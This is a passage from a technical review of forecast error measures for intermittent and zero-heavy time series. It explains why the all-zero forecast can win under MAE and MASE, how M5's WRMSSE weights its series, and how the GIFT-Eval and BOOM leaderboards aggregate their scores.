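A long history can also give a misleading scale if the test period is different. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate this with a series whose level jumps just as the forecasts begin. Suppose a page gets about 10 views a day, usually changing by 2 from one day to the next, and then settles at 110. A method that forecasts 60 misses by 50, while the naive forecast would have missed by 100. The method still has a MASE of 25, because its error is divided by the earlier daily change of 2, so it looks 25 times worse than the naive forecast.

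A spike in the history has the opposite effect. Suppose a Wikipedia page had 10 views on every day of the competition's 803-day history except one, when it had 50,010. The rise to the spike and the fall from it increase MASE's scale to about 125. A forecast of 0 then misses all 10 views on each later day, but its MASE is only 0.08. Its RMSSE is even lower, at 0.004, because squaring gives the spike more weight in the scale. RMSSE is therefore more sensitive than MASE to a single extreme day in the history, though it is less sensitive to a history that is almost all zeros.

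### Why scores at different horizons are not comparable

The naive forecast predicts only one step ahead in the history, while a method may have to predict 56 steps ahead in the test period, which is usually harder. A MASE above 1 can therefore be a good result.

A random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step, shows how large the effect is. The naive forecast is the best possible forecast for such a series, because the steps are unpredictable. After h steps, the variances of h independent steps have added up, so the typical distance from the starting point is √h times as large as after one step. With normally distributed steps and a long history, the expected MASE of the naive forecast over a horizon H is the average of these square roots:

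expected MASE = (√1 + √2 + … + √H) / H

For RMSSE, the average squared miss grows in proportion to h, and the score is about √((H + 1)/2).

| Horizon | Dataset with this horizon | MASE of the naive forecast | RMSSE of the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Tourism, yearly | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| 6 | M3, first six steps | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| 28 | M5 | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| 56 | NN5 | 5.05 | 5.34 |
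| 62 | Wikipedia | 5.31 | 5.61 |

If the series in these datasets were random walks, as in the table, the same method on the same series would have a MASE of 1.8 over six steps and 5.05 over 56. A method with a MASE of 3 over 56 steps would therefore be far better than one with a MASE of 1.7 over six.

If a product's sales each day are independent of the previous day's, day 56 is no harder to forecast than day 1, and the naive forecast has an expected MASE of 1 at every horizon. Many intermittent series are probably closer to this case than to a random walk, where errors grow with the horizon. In a mixed collection, series that resemble random walks therefore have more influence on the average MASE at longer horizons. This makes it harder to interpret leaderboards that average MASE over datasets with different horizons.

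A seasonal scale reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. Suppose each weekday's withdrawals follow their own random walk from week to week. A 56-day seasonal naive forecast then extends one to eight weeks ahead, and its expected MASE is 2.04 instead of 5.05.

When Hyndman and Koehler applied MASE to the M3 data, they correctly interpreted a value of 2 as meaning that the errors were about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors in the history. Software guides often don't mention that the naive errors are one-step errors from the history. TAF Society's *Time Series Forecasting Metrics* rates a MASE of 1 as break-even and anything above 1.5 as "Very Poor". By that standard, the best possible forecast of a random walk over 56 steps would be rated "Very Poor". SAP's forecasting software help page, *Expected MASE*, describes the measure as valid for any horizon and interprets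 a value above 1 as meaning that the model did worse than the naive one. That interpretation is right only if the naive model's errors come from forecasts equally far ahead.

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend calculating the scale from naive forecasts that cover the same horizon as the forecasts being evaluated. For a four-year horizon, the scale would average the naive forecast's errors at one, two, three and four years ahead within the historical data, and the naive forecast would again score about 1 on a random walk. They concede that this is more complicated to program and explain. It also needs a longer history. A yearly tourism series with seven values contains only three pairs of values four years apart, and the periods they span overlap.

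None of this affects a comparison of methods on one series at one horizon. The simplest way to judge whether a method beats the naive forecast is to score both on the same test period and list the scores side by side.

### How M5 adapted the measure

The M5 organisers needed a measure for 28-day forecasts of products that often go unsold. Makridakis and colleagues made three changes to MASE. One was to use squared errors, hence RMSSE, because forecasts close to 0 would have scored well on absolute errors, while the competition's goal was to forecast average sales.

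They also started the scale at each product's first sale. Many products entered the stores years after the data begin, and the zeros before that date don't reflect how much sales vary. For a product that went on sale 96 days before the end of the 1,941-day history, counting the earlier days would add 1,845 daily changes, all but one of them 0. Leaving aside the jump on the first day of sales, the average squared change would be about one-twentieth as large and the RMSSE 4.5 times as high. The correction does not cover later interruptions, so if a store stops selling a product for a year and then resumes, the zeros in between still lower the scale.

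The third change was to weight the series by revenue. Each weight depends on the series' dollar sales in the last 28 days of the history, and the final score is the weighted sum:

WRMSSE = the sum of weight × RMSSE over all 42,840 series

Suppose two products earned $500 and $20 in those 28 days, and a method has an RMSSE of 0.8 on the first and 3.0 on the second. Within their group, the weighted score is 0.88, compared with a plain average of 1.9. The weights also limit the effect of most near-zero scales. A product that sold once, years ago, has a tiny scale but earned nothing in the last 28 days, so its weight is 0. But a product that was out of stock during those four weeks also has a weight of 0, even if it sells well in the test period.

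The 42,840 series cover 12 levels of detail. Contestants submitted forecasts only for the 30,490 series at the most detailed level, and the organisers added up those forecasts to get the rest. Each level divides up the same sales, so total revenue is the same at every level. Makridakis and colleagues therefore gave all 12 levels equal weight, and noted that the competition served no particular business decision that would have justified different weights.

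Weighting the levels equally makes zeros matter much less in M5. The organisers' web page, University of Nicosia's *M5 competition*, describes most of the 42,840 series as intermittent. But nine of the 12 levels contain only totals for stores, states, categories and departments. These nine levels carry three quarters of the weight with only 154 series, which presumably record sales on nearly every day. The one series for total sales counts as much as all 30,490 series for single products in single stores combined. A team could therefore do well by forecasting the overall level of sales and its weekly pattern accurately, even if its forecasts for slow-moving products were mediocre.

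## Why forecasting zero every day can score best

In the shop example, forecast A (always 0) scored better than forecast B (always 0.6) on both MAE (0.5 against 0.8) and MASE, although it is useless for ordering stock. Forecast A would score better with any divisor, because absolute error is lowest at the median of the possible values, and the median is 0 when more than half of those values are zero.

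### Absolute error and the median

Suppose a forecaster must give the same number for every day of a test period. Raising that number from 0 to a small amount d increases the absolute error by d on each day without a sale and reduces it by at most d on each day with one. If the days without sales outnumber the others, the total error goes up.

The same reasoning works from any starting point. Raising the forecast increases the total error if more than half of the actual values lie at or below it, and reduces the total if more than half lie above it. The total is therefore lowest at the median, where the values split evenly.

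It is also easy to see how much a positive forecast costs. Let z be the share of days without sales. A forecast of f instead of 0 adds f to the miss on each of those days and removes at most f on each of the others, so

MAE(f) − MAE(0) ≥ f × z − f × (1 − z) = f × (2z − 1)

The right-hand side is positive whenever z is above one half. In the shop example, z is 0.75 and f is 0.6, which gives 0.3, the gap between B and A.

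When forecasts are scored by absolute error, zero is the best forecast for any day with a more than 50% chance of no sales, however large the sales might otherwise be. Suppose a dealer has a 49% chance of selling 100 units on a given day and otherwise sells nothing. Average sales are 49 units a day, but forecasting 0 gives an expected absolute error of 49, compared with 49.98 for forecasting 49. If the chance of selling 100 units rises to 51%, the best forecast jumps from 0 to 100.

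The argument so far covers only forecasts that are the same every day. A method that predicts which days will have sales can do better. If a product sells one unit every Saturday and none on other days, six sevenths of its values are zero, but the seasonal naive forecast is always right and the all-zero forecast is wrong once a week. When sales are irregular, the same proof applies to each day's probabilities, so 0 is the best forecast for any day with less than a 50% chance of a sale. To beat the all-zero forecast on MAE, a method has to identify days when a sale is more likely than not, and many intermittent series have few or no such days.

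### Squared error and the mean

For squared errors, let m be the mean of the actual values and split each miss into two parts, (y − m) and (m − f). After squaring and averaging, the cross term disappears because the differences y − m average to 0. What remains is

average squared miss = variance of the actual values + (m − f)²

The forecast affects only the last term, which is 0 when f equals the mean. Over the shop's four test days, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.75. Forecast A's average squared miss is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.00, and B's is 0.75 + 0.01 = 0.76, so B ranks first.

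Statisticians have long known both results. Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, a talk based on a paper about retail sales, applied them to products that sell in small numbers. One example uses Poisson distributions, the standard model for counts of independent events, with averages of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units a day. In all three cases, forecasting the average gives the lowest expected squared error, while forecasting zero gives the lowest expected absolute error. Zero gives the lowest expected absolute error for any Poisson distribution with an average below 0.69 units a day, so it can be the best daily forecast by this measure even for a product that sells 20 units a month.

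Kolassa adds that MASE and the weighted MAPE, which divides total absolute error by total sales, have the same property. Both only rescale the absolute error, so a method tuned on either will tend to forecast too little whenever a few large values pull the mean above the median.

### The all-zero forecast in earlier research

Specialists in spare parts knew about the all-zero forecast long before the recent benchmarks. Prestwich and colleagues credit the idea to Croston, whose method is still the usual starting point for intermittent demand. In one earlier comparison they review, the all-zero forecast beat both Croston's method and exponential smoothing on lumpy demand under a modified MAPE, but lost to both under squared error. They also cite another study's observation that forecasting all zeros has no practical use for inventory control.

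Their own simulations show the same reversal. They generated random demand, ran each method for 10,000 periods to let it settle, and then measured its errors over the next 100,000.

| Simulated demand | Measure | All-zero forecast | Variant of Croston's method | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 20% of periods, almost always one unit | MAE | 0.201 | 0.318 | 0.321 |
| | Mean squared error | 0.202 | 0.163 | 0.169 |
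| In 20% of periods, sizes vary widely | MAE | 0.772 | 1.232 | 1.257 |
| | Mean squared error | 7.36 | 6.83 | 7.10 |
| In 50% of periods, almost always one unit | MAE | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| | Mean squared error | 0.500 | 0.256 | 0.263 |

The tie on MAE in the last case follows from the proof. If half the values are 0 and half are 1, every constant forecast between 0 and 1 has an MAE of 0.5. MAE then cannot distinguish a useless forecast from a good one, although the all-zero forecast's squared error is nearly twice as high.

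### A pretrained model that forecasts close to zero

Ebrahim and El-Kotory found that this affects current pretrained models too. Their artificial series could not have been in the training data for TimesFM-3, released in August 2026. In their intermittent process, each period has a 0.3 probability of demand, independent of other periods. Demand averages 5 units when it occurs, or 1.5 units a period overall. They generated 200 series at each of four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 periods) and asked for forecasts of the next 12 periods.

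For this process, the expected absolute error is 1.5 when forecasting zero and 2.1 when forecasting the true mean. Even a forecaster who knew the process exactly would have a 40% higher MAE by forecasting the mean. The mean has the lower expected squared error, at 6.45 compared with 8.7 for zero.

In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's tests, the all-zero forecast had the lowest MASE of any method at every length. In the comparison they had planned before making any forecasts, which did not include the all-zero forecast, TimesFM-3's MASE was 21.7% to 26.5% below that of the best general-purpose classical method. They later added the all-zero forecast and six methods designed for intermittent demand, and TimesFM-3 had a lower MASE than all six at every length.

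| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Average error (forecast minus actual), scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero | 0.668 to 0.718 | 0.785 to 0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683 to 0.780 | 0.774 to 0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, average of its quantiles | 0.915 to 1.002 | 0.694 to 0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Variant of Croston's method | 0.921 to 1.025 | 0.694 to 0.763 | −0.04 to 0.05 |
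| Mean of the history | 0.924 to 0.975 | 0.692 to 0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The ranges cover the four history lengths, and the last column uses the same divisor as MASE. The all-zero forecast can only be too low, so its average error is its MASE with a minus sign. TimesFM-3's average error is almost as negative, so most of its apparent accuracy came from forecasting values close to zero. Four other pretrained models, TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2 and TiRex, behaved similarly.

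Averaging TimesFM-3's quantiles can give a better forecast of mean sales than its point forecast does. For each period, the model produces nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and uses the median as its point forecast. For the shop's ten days of history, with seven zeros and sales of 1, 2 and 3, this would give seven quantiles of 0, one of 1 and one of 2. Their median is 0 and their average is 0.33. The average is still below the true mean of 0.6 because the nine quantiles leave out the top of the distribution, but it is closer than 0. On the simulated series, averaging the quantiles nearly eliminated TimesFM-3's bias and lowered its RMSSE to the level of the Croston variant. It also raised the MASE by about a third, so anyone who judged by MASE would have rejected the change.

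sMAPE gives yet another result. TimesFM-3's medians were close to 0 but seldom exactly 0, and its sMAPE was between 192 and 199 out of a possible 200. The all-zero forecast has an expected sMAPE of 60 on this process if 0/0 counts as 0.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory ran the all-zero comparison only after seeing the first results, and they note that their process favours simple benchmarks. Demand in that process is independent from period to period, so past demand doesn't help predict which periods will have any. Real sales history often does help, for example when a shop has more customers on Saturdays.

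### Predicting which days will have sales

The main experiment in *When, Not How Much* tested whether pretrained models detect such clues in real data. Schoess and von Wangenheim gave 12 models a year of daily history, or two weeks of hourly history, and had them forecast the next 64 values. They ignored the amounts and checked only whether the periods with the highest forecasts were the ones with activity. Their main score, based on average precision, is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. An all-zero forecast and Croston's method both score 0 because they predict the same value for all 64 periods.

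The paper compared the models with simple references that need no training, such as the average for each weekday in the history or a ranking that puts earlier days first. For each dataset, it used the reference that did best on separate validation data. It also trained two kinds of classifier to predict activity directly. One uses a pretrained model's internal representation of the history, and the other applies decision trees to the raw history.

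| Dataset | Score of the reference | Gain of the best model forecast | Gain of the best classifier on a model's representation | Gain of decision trees on the raw history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon customers' purchases | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Favorita sales | 0.103 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| M5 sales | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| New York taxi pickups | 0.185 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.039 |
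| Wikipedia page views | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.057 | 0.161 |

No model's forecast gained more than 0.031 over the reference. On a second score, which weights all pairs of active and inactive periods equally, the typical model was worse than the reference on all five datasets. The last two columns show that the histories of Favorita and Wikipedia in particular contain much more information about when activity occurs than the models' forecasts use. (For Wikipedia, activity means recorded views.)

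Median forecasts are part of the reason the gains are small. A median is 0 whether the chance of a sale is 1% or 49%, so it cannot show which of those two days is more likely to have a sale. Seven of the 12 models output medians, and outside the Amazon data, their forecasts were close to zero for all 64 periods in 11% to 54% of the test windows. The other five models output averages or similar values and almost never produced such forecasts. Yet their rankings were no better, so Schoess and von Wangenheim conclude that medians alone cannot explain the small gains.

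Averaging the quantiles also helped here, clearly improving the ranking in 27 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, including all seven median-based models on Favorita, M5 and the taxi data. The largest gain over the reference rose from 0.031 to 0.057. On Wikipedia, only two of the seven models clearly improved.

### Forecast accuracy and filled orders

A low error is useful to a business only if it leads to better decisions. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, tested whether it does, using data from a company that supplies spare parts under contract. An order there counts as filled only if every part in it is available. They fed the forecasts of 38 methods into the same stock rule and replayed 20,330 real orders.

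The rule sets each part's target stock at seven months of forecast demand plus a safety margin. The seven months cover the six-month delivery time and the one month between reviews. If a forecast is one unit a month too low, the target is seven units too low.

| Method | Rank by MASE | Orders filled | Stock relative to the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 55.8% | 0.96 |
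| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 3 | 56.7% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 8 | 54.4% | 0.37 |
| Naive forecast | 11 | 62.7% | 1.00 |
| Croston's method | 35 | 85.8% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA (forecasts totals of several periods) | 37 | 90.6% | 1.49 |

Across all 38 methods, the more accurate ones tended to fill fewer orders (rank correlation −0.555). Chin and colleagues attribute this mainly to bias. In a sample of 500 parts, TimesFM forecast about 8 units too few per part over a year, while Croston's method forecast about 9 too many. More than half of the absolute error of Croston's method came from months without demand. Its forecasts for those months were too high, but they built up stock for later orders.

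One test isolated the effect of bias by multiplying TimesFM's forecasts by a constant. MASE was lowest at a factor of 0.75, even though the original forecasts were already too low. Removing the bias required a factor of about 1.39. At that factor, the stock could fully meet demand in 67.7% of the months that had any, compared with 58.5% at 0.75.

Chin and colleagues use an unusual form of MASE in this study. They score the forecast of total demand over six months and usually divide its error by the error of a simple forecast for the same six months, which makes the measure a relative error. A six-month total is also zero less often than one month's demand, so the median argument applies less strongly, although skewed demand still keeps the median below the mean.

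The negative correlation shrank to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant when each method could use the safety margin that minimised its own costs. For a similar service measure on single parts, it was −0.173 on a public collection of spare parts and +0.359 on monthly M5 sales, where only about 5% of the test months were zero. More stock nearly always fills more orders, so the share of filled orders is as easy to exploit as MAE unless the cost of the stock also counts. For example, a forecast of a million units a month would fill every order.

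### When zero is the right forecast

The all-zero forecast is defensible if a unit too many costs exactly as much as a unit too few, because the absolute error then measures the real cost and the median is the right forecast. Kolassa recommends considering what forecast errors cost.

Suppose a café makes a special sandwich for £2, sells it for £4 and throws it away if nobody buys it that day. Making one too many costs £2, and making one too few loses £2 of profit. If the chance of a customer is 30%, the café should make none. More generally, let o be the cost of a unit left over and u the cost of a unit short. Stocking one more unit pays off if the chance of needing it is greater than

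o / (o + u)

With equal costs, this threshold is 50%, which corresponds to the median. But a spare part can stay on the shelf until somebody needs it. If holding it costs £1 and being without it costs £9, the threshold is 10%, and the right stock level is the 90th percentile of demand rather than the median or the mean.

Even with equal costs, daily medians are a poor guide to an order that covers several days, because medians can't be added over days as means can. In the process that Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulated, the median for each period is 0, so the medians for 12 periods add up to 0. Yet the chance of no demand in 12 periods is only 1.4%, and the average total is 18 units. A forecast of 0 can therefore be right for each day and still lead to a badly wrong order.

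### What to report instead of MAE or MASE

The simplest remedy is to use RMSSE, a squared-error measure, as M5 did. The all-zero forecast then loses on average, but only narrowly when sales are rare. If a product sells one unit on 5% of days, forecasting the true mean gives a root mean squared error only 2.5% lower than forecasting zero. For such a product, 24% of 28-day tests contain no sale, and in those tests zero is the best forecast under any sensible measure. Separating methods reliably with RMSSE on such products therefore requires many series or many test windows. A single very large sale can also dominate the result.

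Kolassa advises anyone who reports MAE or MASE to report the average error as well. In the shop example, this is −0.5 for A and +0.1 for B, which shows that A is much more biased. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so a forecast that places the 2-unit sale on day 14, two days late, has an average error of 0.

A measure called periods in stock accounts for timing. It adds up each day's running total of forecast minus sales, as if the shop had ordered the forecast amount each day. For A, the running totals are 0, −2, −2 and −2, which add up to −6. For B, they are 0.6, −0.8, −0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0. The forecast for day 14 scores −4, because the shop is two units short for two days. On the simulated series, TimesFM-3's median scored −81 to −74, close to the all-zero forecast's −91 to −81, while the average of its quantiles scored near 0 (−10 to −4). Positive and negative totals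 can cancel here too, as B's do, so the measure works best alongside RMSSE.

The mean-based measures of Prestwich and colleagues suit simulations better than real data, but in simulations they rank the all-zero forecast last. In the first simulation above, the mean-based MAE is 0.03 for the Croston variant, 0.07 for exponential smoothing and 0.20 for the all-zero forecast. However, Prestwich and colleagues took it as an axiom that Croston's method should rank first, exponential smoothing second and the all-zero forecast last, and they judged measures by whether they gave this order. This test is fair for the all-zero forecast but weaker for the other two. Squared error passed it at first but failed when demand came in streaks. Recent demand helps to predict the next period during a streak, so exponential smoothing may really have been better there.

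A benchmark can score several quantiles of the forecast distribution instead of choosing between the median and the mean. The usual score is the pinball loss, averaged over the quantiles. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which actual demand exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. This approach suits stock decisions because the right stock level is itself a quantile. It can also distinguish between forecasts that have the same median and mean. Kolassa gives two distributions, both with a median of 0 and a mean of 0.4, in which the chance of selling more than three units is 0.08% and 2.6% respectively.

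On the simulated series, using the quantiles of each series' own history as the forecast gave a scaled pinball loss of 0.282 to 0.314, slightly better than TimesFM-3's 0.288 to 0.325. Forecasting 0 at all nine quantiles gives a loss of half the MASE, or about 0.33 to 0.36. That is a little worse than both, and roughly the same as the classical methods (0.341 to 0.380), whose quantiles allow for negative demand. The loss is an average over evenly spaced quantiles, so it gives little weight to the upper ones, which matter most to a supplier of spare parts. Reporting the loss at the 90th percentile separately would help.

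Average demand is the chance of a sale multiplied by the average size of a sale, and some decisions depend on only one of these. Suppose a shop has a 10% chance of selling 20 units on Monday and a 50% chance of selling 2 on Tuesday. Monday has the higher average, at 2 units against 1, but if the shop can staff its counter on only one day and wants to serve a customer, it should choose Tuesday. The ranking score in *When, Not How Much* covers the chance of a sale. A separate score, calculated only on days with a sale, would cover the size. Neither score is enough alone, since the first doesn't measure amounts and the second doesn't penalize forecasts that are too high on days without sales.

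Current models don't yet make these separate scores easy to use. When Schoess and von Wangenheim estimated the chance of activity from the models' quantiles, the estimates produced a worse ranking than the ordinary forecasts in 48 of 50 cases. Chin and colleagues combined separate estimates of whether demand would occur and how large it would be, using the pretrained model Chronos-2 for the amounts. For the same level of service, setting stock from the full distribution of this combined forecast needed about 1.6 times as much stock as a simpler correction that rescaled Chronos-2's input by the average of the months with demand. For many parts with rare demand, the quantile that determined the stock level was still 0.

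## Combining scores over thousands of series

A leaderboard shows one or two numbers for each method, each summarising thousands or millions of individual errors. M5 weighted the series by revenue, but most collections have no revenue figures and need another rule. Different rules can produce opposite rankings from the same forecasts, even when every series has a valid score.

### From single errors to one score

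The calculation usually has four steps, and zeros affect each of them.

| Step | Common rule | Effect of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| From periods to a test window | Average the absolute misses | A forecast of 0 does best where most periods are 0 |
| From windows to a series | Average the windows | Long inactive stretches add many windows in which a forecast of 0 is right |
| From series to a dataset | Average the scaled errors, or add up all misses and divide by total volume | Nearly empty series dominate the average but hardly affect the pooled result |
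| From datasets to the leaderboard | Divide by the seasonal naive forecast's score and take the geometric mean, or average the ranks | A score of 0 on one dataset makes the geometric mean 0, and a seasonal naive score of 0 leaves it undefined |

The second and third steps often merge into one average over all windows, which gives more weight to series with more windows. Suppose an older product has 20 test windows, each with a MASE of 0.5, and a new product has one window with a MASE of 2. The average is 0.57 over the 21 windows, which describes a typical forecast, but 1.25 over the two products, which describes a typical product.

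One result in *When, Not How Much* depended on how the scores were weighted. On the sparse Wikipedia pages, the best of the 12 pretrained models narrowly beat the simple reference when every window counted equally, but the reference beat all 12 when every page counted equally.

### Averaging or pooling the series

The mean of the series' scores is the most common summary, but one page with a tiny scale can account for half of it. The median removes that influence, but if most pages are nearly empty, it is the score of a nearly empty page. Ranking the methods on each series and averaging the ranks also limits the influence of extreme scores, but it discards how far apart the methods' scores are. An error of 0.051 views a day instead of 0.050 on a nearly empty page can then worsen a method's average rank as much as an error of 10,000 on a popular page.

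These three summaries give every series the same weight. A pooled measure weights them by volume, because it adds up the misses of all series before dividing once. The simplest is the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), also known as the normalised deviation:

WAPE = sum of |y − f| / sum of |y|, over all periods of all series

The divisor in WAPE is 0 only if every series is zero throughout the test period. On data without negative values, the all-zero forecast has a WAPE of exactly 100%, because its errors are as large as the actual values. This is a useful reference point, but a forecast with a WAPE above 100% may still be useful. If every product in a collection sells one unit on 5% of days, forecasting the true mean gives an expected WAPE of 190%, because WAPE favours medians, as MAE does.

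Probabilistic forecasts have a pooled measure of their own, the weighted quantile loss. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, give the version that GIFT-Eval uses. For each quantile level:

weighted quantile loss = 2 × sum of the pinball losses / sum of |y|

The benchmark averages this loss over nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%, and reports the result as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The average approximates the exact CRPS, which measures the distance between a whole forecast distribution and the actual value. With the factor of 2, the loss at the median equals the WAPE. A method that forecasts the same number at all nine levels also has a CRPS equal to its WAPE, so forecasting 0 throughout scores exactly 1.

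### One busy page and 99 nearly empty ones

Suppose a dataset has 100 Wikipedia pages and a 20-day test period. One page gets about 10,000 views a day, and its count usually changes by 500 from one day to the next. Each of the other 99 pages gets one view every 20 days, so its average daily change, which MASE uses as its scale, is 0.1.

Method 1's forecast for the busy page is off by 400 views a day, and it forecasts 0.2 views a day for each of the others, four times their true average. Method 2's forecast for the busy page is off by 1,000 views a day, and it forecasts 0 for the others. The third column shows a forecast of 0 for every page, including the busy one.

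| | Method 1 | Method 2 | All-zero forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASE on the busy page | 0.8 | 2.0 | 20 |
| MASE on each nearly empty page | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean MASE | 2.29 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Median MASE | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean rank | 2.98 | 1.505 | 1.515 |
| WAPE | 4.2% | 10.0% | 100% |

Method 2's mean MASE is less than a quarter of method 1's, although method 2 is much worse on the page with 99.95% of the views. Even the all-zero forecast, which predicts no views for that page, beats method 1 on the mean, the median and the mean rank. The all-zero forecast and method 2 also have almost the same mean rank.

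WAPE reverses the order, but the other 99 pages barely affect it. If method 1 forecast all of them perfectly, its WAPE would fall only from 4.2% to 4.0%. That is acceptable for planning server capacity, but for a shop with one bestseller and 99 spare parts, WAPE would be a poor guide to whether the method can forecast the parts at all.

Pooling can also make a method look skilful at something it cannot do. *When, Not How Much* gives an example with two four-day windows, in which the first series is active on two days and the second on one. A forecast of 1 for every day of the first series and 0 for every day of the second contains no information about which days in each window are active. But if all eight days go into one ranking, an active day has the higher forecast in 63% of its pairings with inactive days (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance, because the forecast is higher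 for the busier series. Schoess and von Wangenheim therefore rank the days within each window separately.

### How four leaderboards score

Four current public leaderboards divide each method's score by that of the seasonal naive forecast on the same test data. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) covers about 144,000 series from seven domains. *This Time is Different* (2025) describes BOOM, which contains measurements that the monitoring company Datadog took of its own computer systems, such as memory use and failed requests. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) and *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the other two, which are both general benchmarks.

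| | GIFT-Eval | BOOM | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that counts once | 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon | Each series at each horizon that fits its test period | 100 tasks | 98 combinations of dataset and horizon |
| Point forecasts | MASE | MASE | MASE | MASE |
| Quantile forecasts | CRPS divided by volume | CRPS divided by volume | Scaled quantile loss | CRPS |
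| Average of the ratios | Geometric mean | Geometric mean after adding 0.00001 | Geometric mean, with ratios limited to between 0.01 and 100 | Geometric mean |
| Flat or all-zero series | No separate set | Separate set, scored by plain MAE and CRPS | Organisers checked that no scale is close to 0 | Flagged before release, then reviewed by people |

#### GIFT-Eval

The 2024 paper measured point forecasts by MAPE, a poor choice for data with zeros, but by May 2025 the leaderboard reported MASE. *Morpheus-2.0* (2026) describes the current procedure. MASE divides each series' error by a seasonal scale computed from that series' history, and CRPS sums the losses over a whole configuration (a combination of dataset, frequency and horizon) and divides by its total volume. TimesFM-3 scores 0.456 overall on CRPS and 0.667 on MASE, which means its MASE is typically a third lower than the seasonal naive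 forecast's.

Dividing the methods' scores by the seasonal naive score makes them easier to read but cannot change their ranking. The geometric mean of the ratios equals the method's geometric mean divided by the seasonal naive forecast's, and that divisor is the same for every method. For the same reason, the higher MASE values at long horizons do not distort comparisons across configurations. But series with small scales still dominate the MASE within a configuration.

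The two GIFT-Eval measures can therefore rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. In the example of the 100 pages, suppose the seasonal naive forecast misses the busy page by 800 views a day and predicts each of the rare views on the wrong day. Its mean MASE is then 1.01 and its WAPE is 8.1%. Method 1 would score 2.27 on MASE and 0.52 on CRPS (with the same number at all nine levels), while method 2 would score 0.51 on MASE and 1.24 on CRPS.

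Every configuration has the same weight, however many series it contains. The average ranks that Aksu and colleagues report by domain imply that 32 of the 97 configurations are about energy and six are about economics and finance. Energy therefore has a third of the weight in the overall score but 1.4% of the series, while economics and finance have 6% of the weight and 69% of the series. Sales, a typical source of intermittent series, has four configurations. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) instead weights datasets by size when it averages results on the M competitions.

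*GIFT-Eval* does not put flat series in a separate set, so their effect depends on the scoring software, which *TW3Cast* (2026) identifies as the evaluation routine of the GluonTS library. An all-zero series causes no problem in the pooled CRPS as long as another series in the configuration has nonzero values. In MASE, the scale for an all-zero series is 0, so the library has to exclude the series or replace the result.

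#### Ranks that depend on the other entries

GIFT-Eval also ranks all entries on each configuration and orders the displayed results by average rank. The order of two methods can therefore depend on which other methods are entered. Suppose A beats B on two datasets and B beats A on a third, so A leads with a mean rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two new methods then finish last on the first two datasets but between B and A on the third. A's mean rank rises to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though the forecasts from A and B are unchanged.

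Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, looked for such reversals in the histories of four leaderboards, including GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. They found 43 reversed pairs among top-ten entries whose own results had not changed. In one week, three new submissions to GIFT-Eval reversed the order of three existing entries. The geometric mean cannot produce such reversals because it uses only each method's own scores and the fixed seasonal naive scores.

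Mean ranks are especially fragile where many models forecast values close to 0, because the ranking spreads the models over many places even though their errors are almost equal. Exact ties also need a rule. *TW3Cast* gives tied entries the lowest rank number among them, while fev-bench counts a tie as half a win for each.

#### BOOM

System measurements often stay constant for hours and then jump. A model can forecast such a constant stretch perfectly, which gives an error ratio of 0 and would make the ordinary geometric mean 0, so BOOM uses an adapted version of GIFT-Eval's rules. Adding 0.00001 before taking logarithms keeps the result positive, but a perfect forecast still has a large influence. If a model is exactly right on a few flat series that make up 1% of the test cases and matches the seasonal naive forecast on the rest, its overall score is 0.89, an apparent improvement of 11%.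 With fev-bench's lower limit of 0.01 for each ratio, the score would be 0.95, an apparent improvement of 5%.

A second rule covers cases where the seasonal naive forecast has zero error, in either the history or the test period. Each BOOM series is a group of up to 100 related measurements. If the naive forecast has zero error in any window of any measurement, the organisers move the whole group to a separate set, for which they report the ordinary averages of MAE and CRPS. Sikder and Pillutla count 2,554 series on the main leaderboard and 2,807 in the full benchmark, so the separate set presumably contains the other 253, or 9%.

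The models did very well on this set, with MAEs from 0.000 to 0.014 on normalised data. Ratios of such small errors would be a poor guide to which model is better. Toto, Datadog's own model, had one of the higher CRPS values because its forecast ranges were too wide on some flat series. The main score does not reflect this fault, which matters to an engineer who wants to know whether a constant signal will stay constant.

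Where CRPS is still infinite or undefined because the actual values are all 0, BOOM replaces it with the mean CRPS of the remaining series. This keeps the average finite, but a model that correctly forecasts a window of zeros may get an average score for it instead of a perfect one.

BOOM also gives longer series more weight. A series counts three times, once per forecast horizon, if its test period is long enough for the longest of the three horizons, while a short one counts once. The 2,807 series produce 7,416 test cases.

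#### fev-bench and TIME

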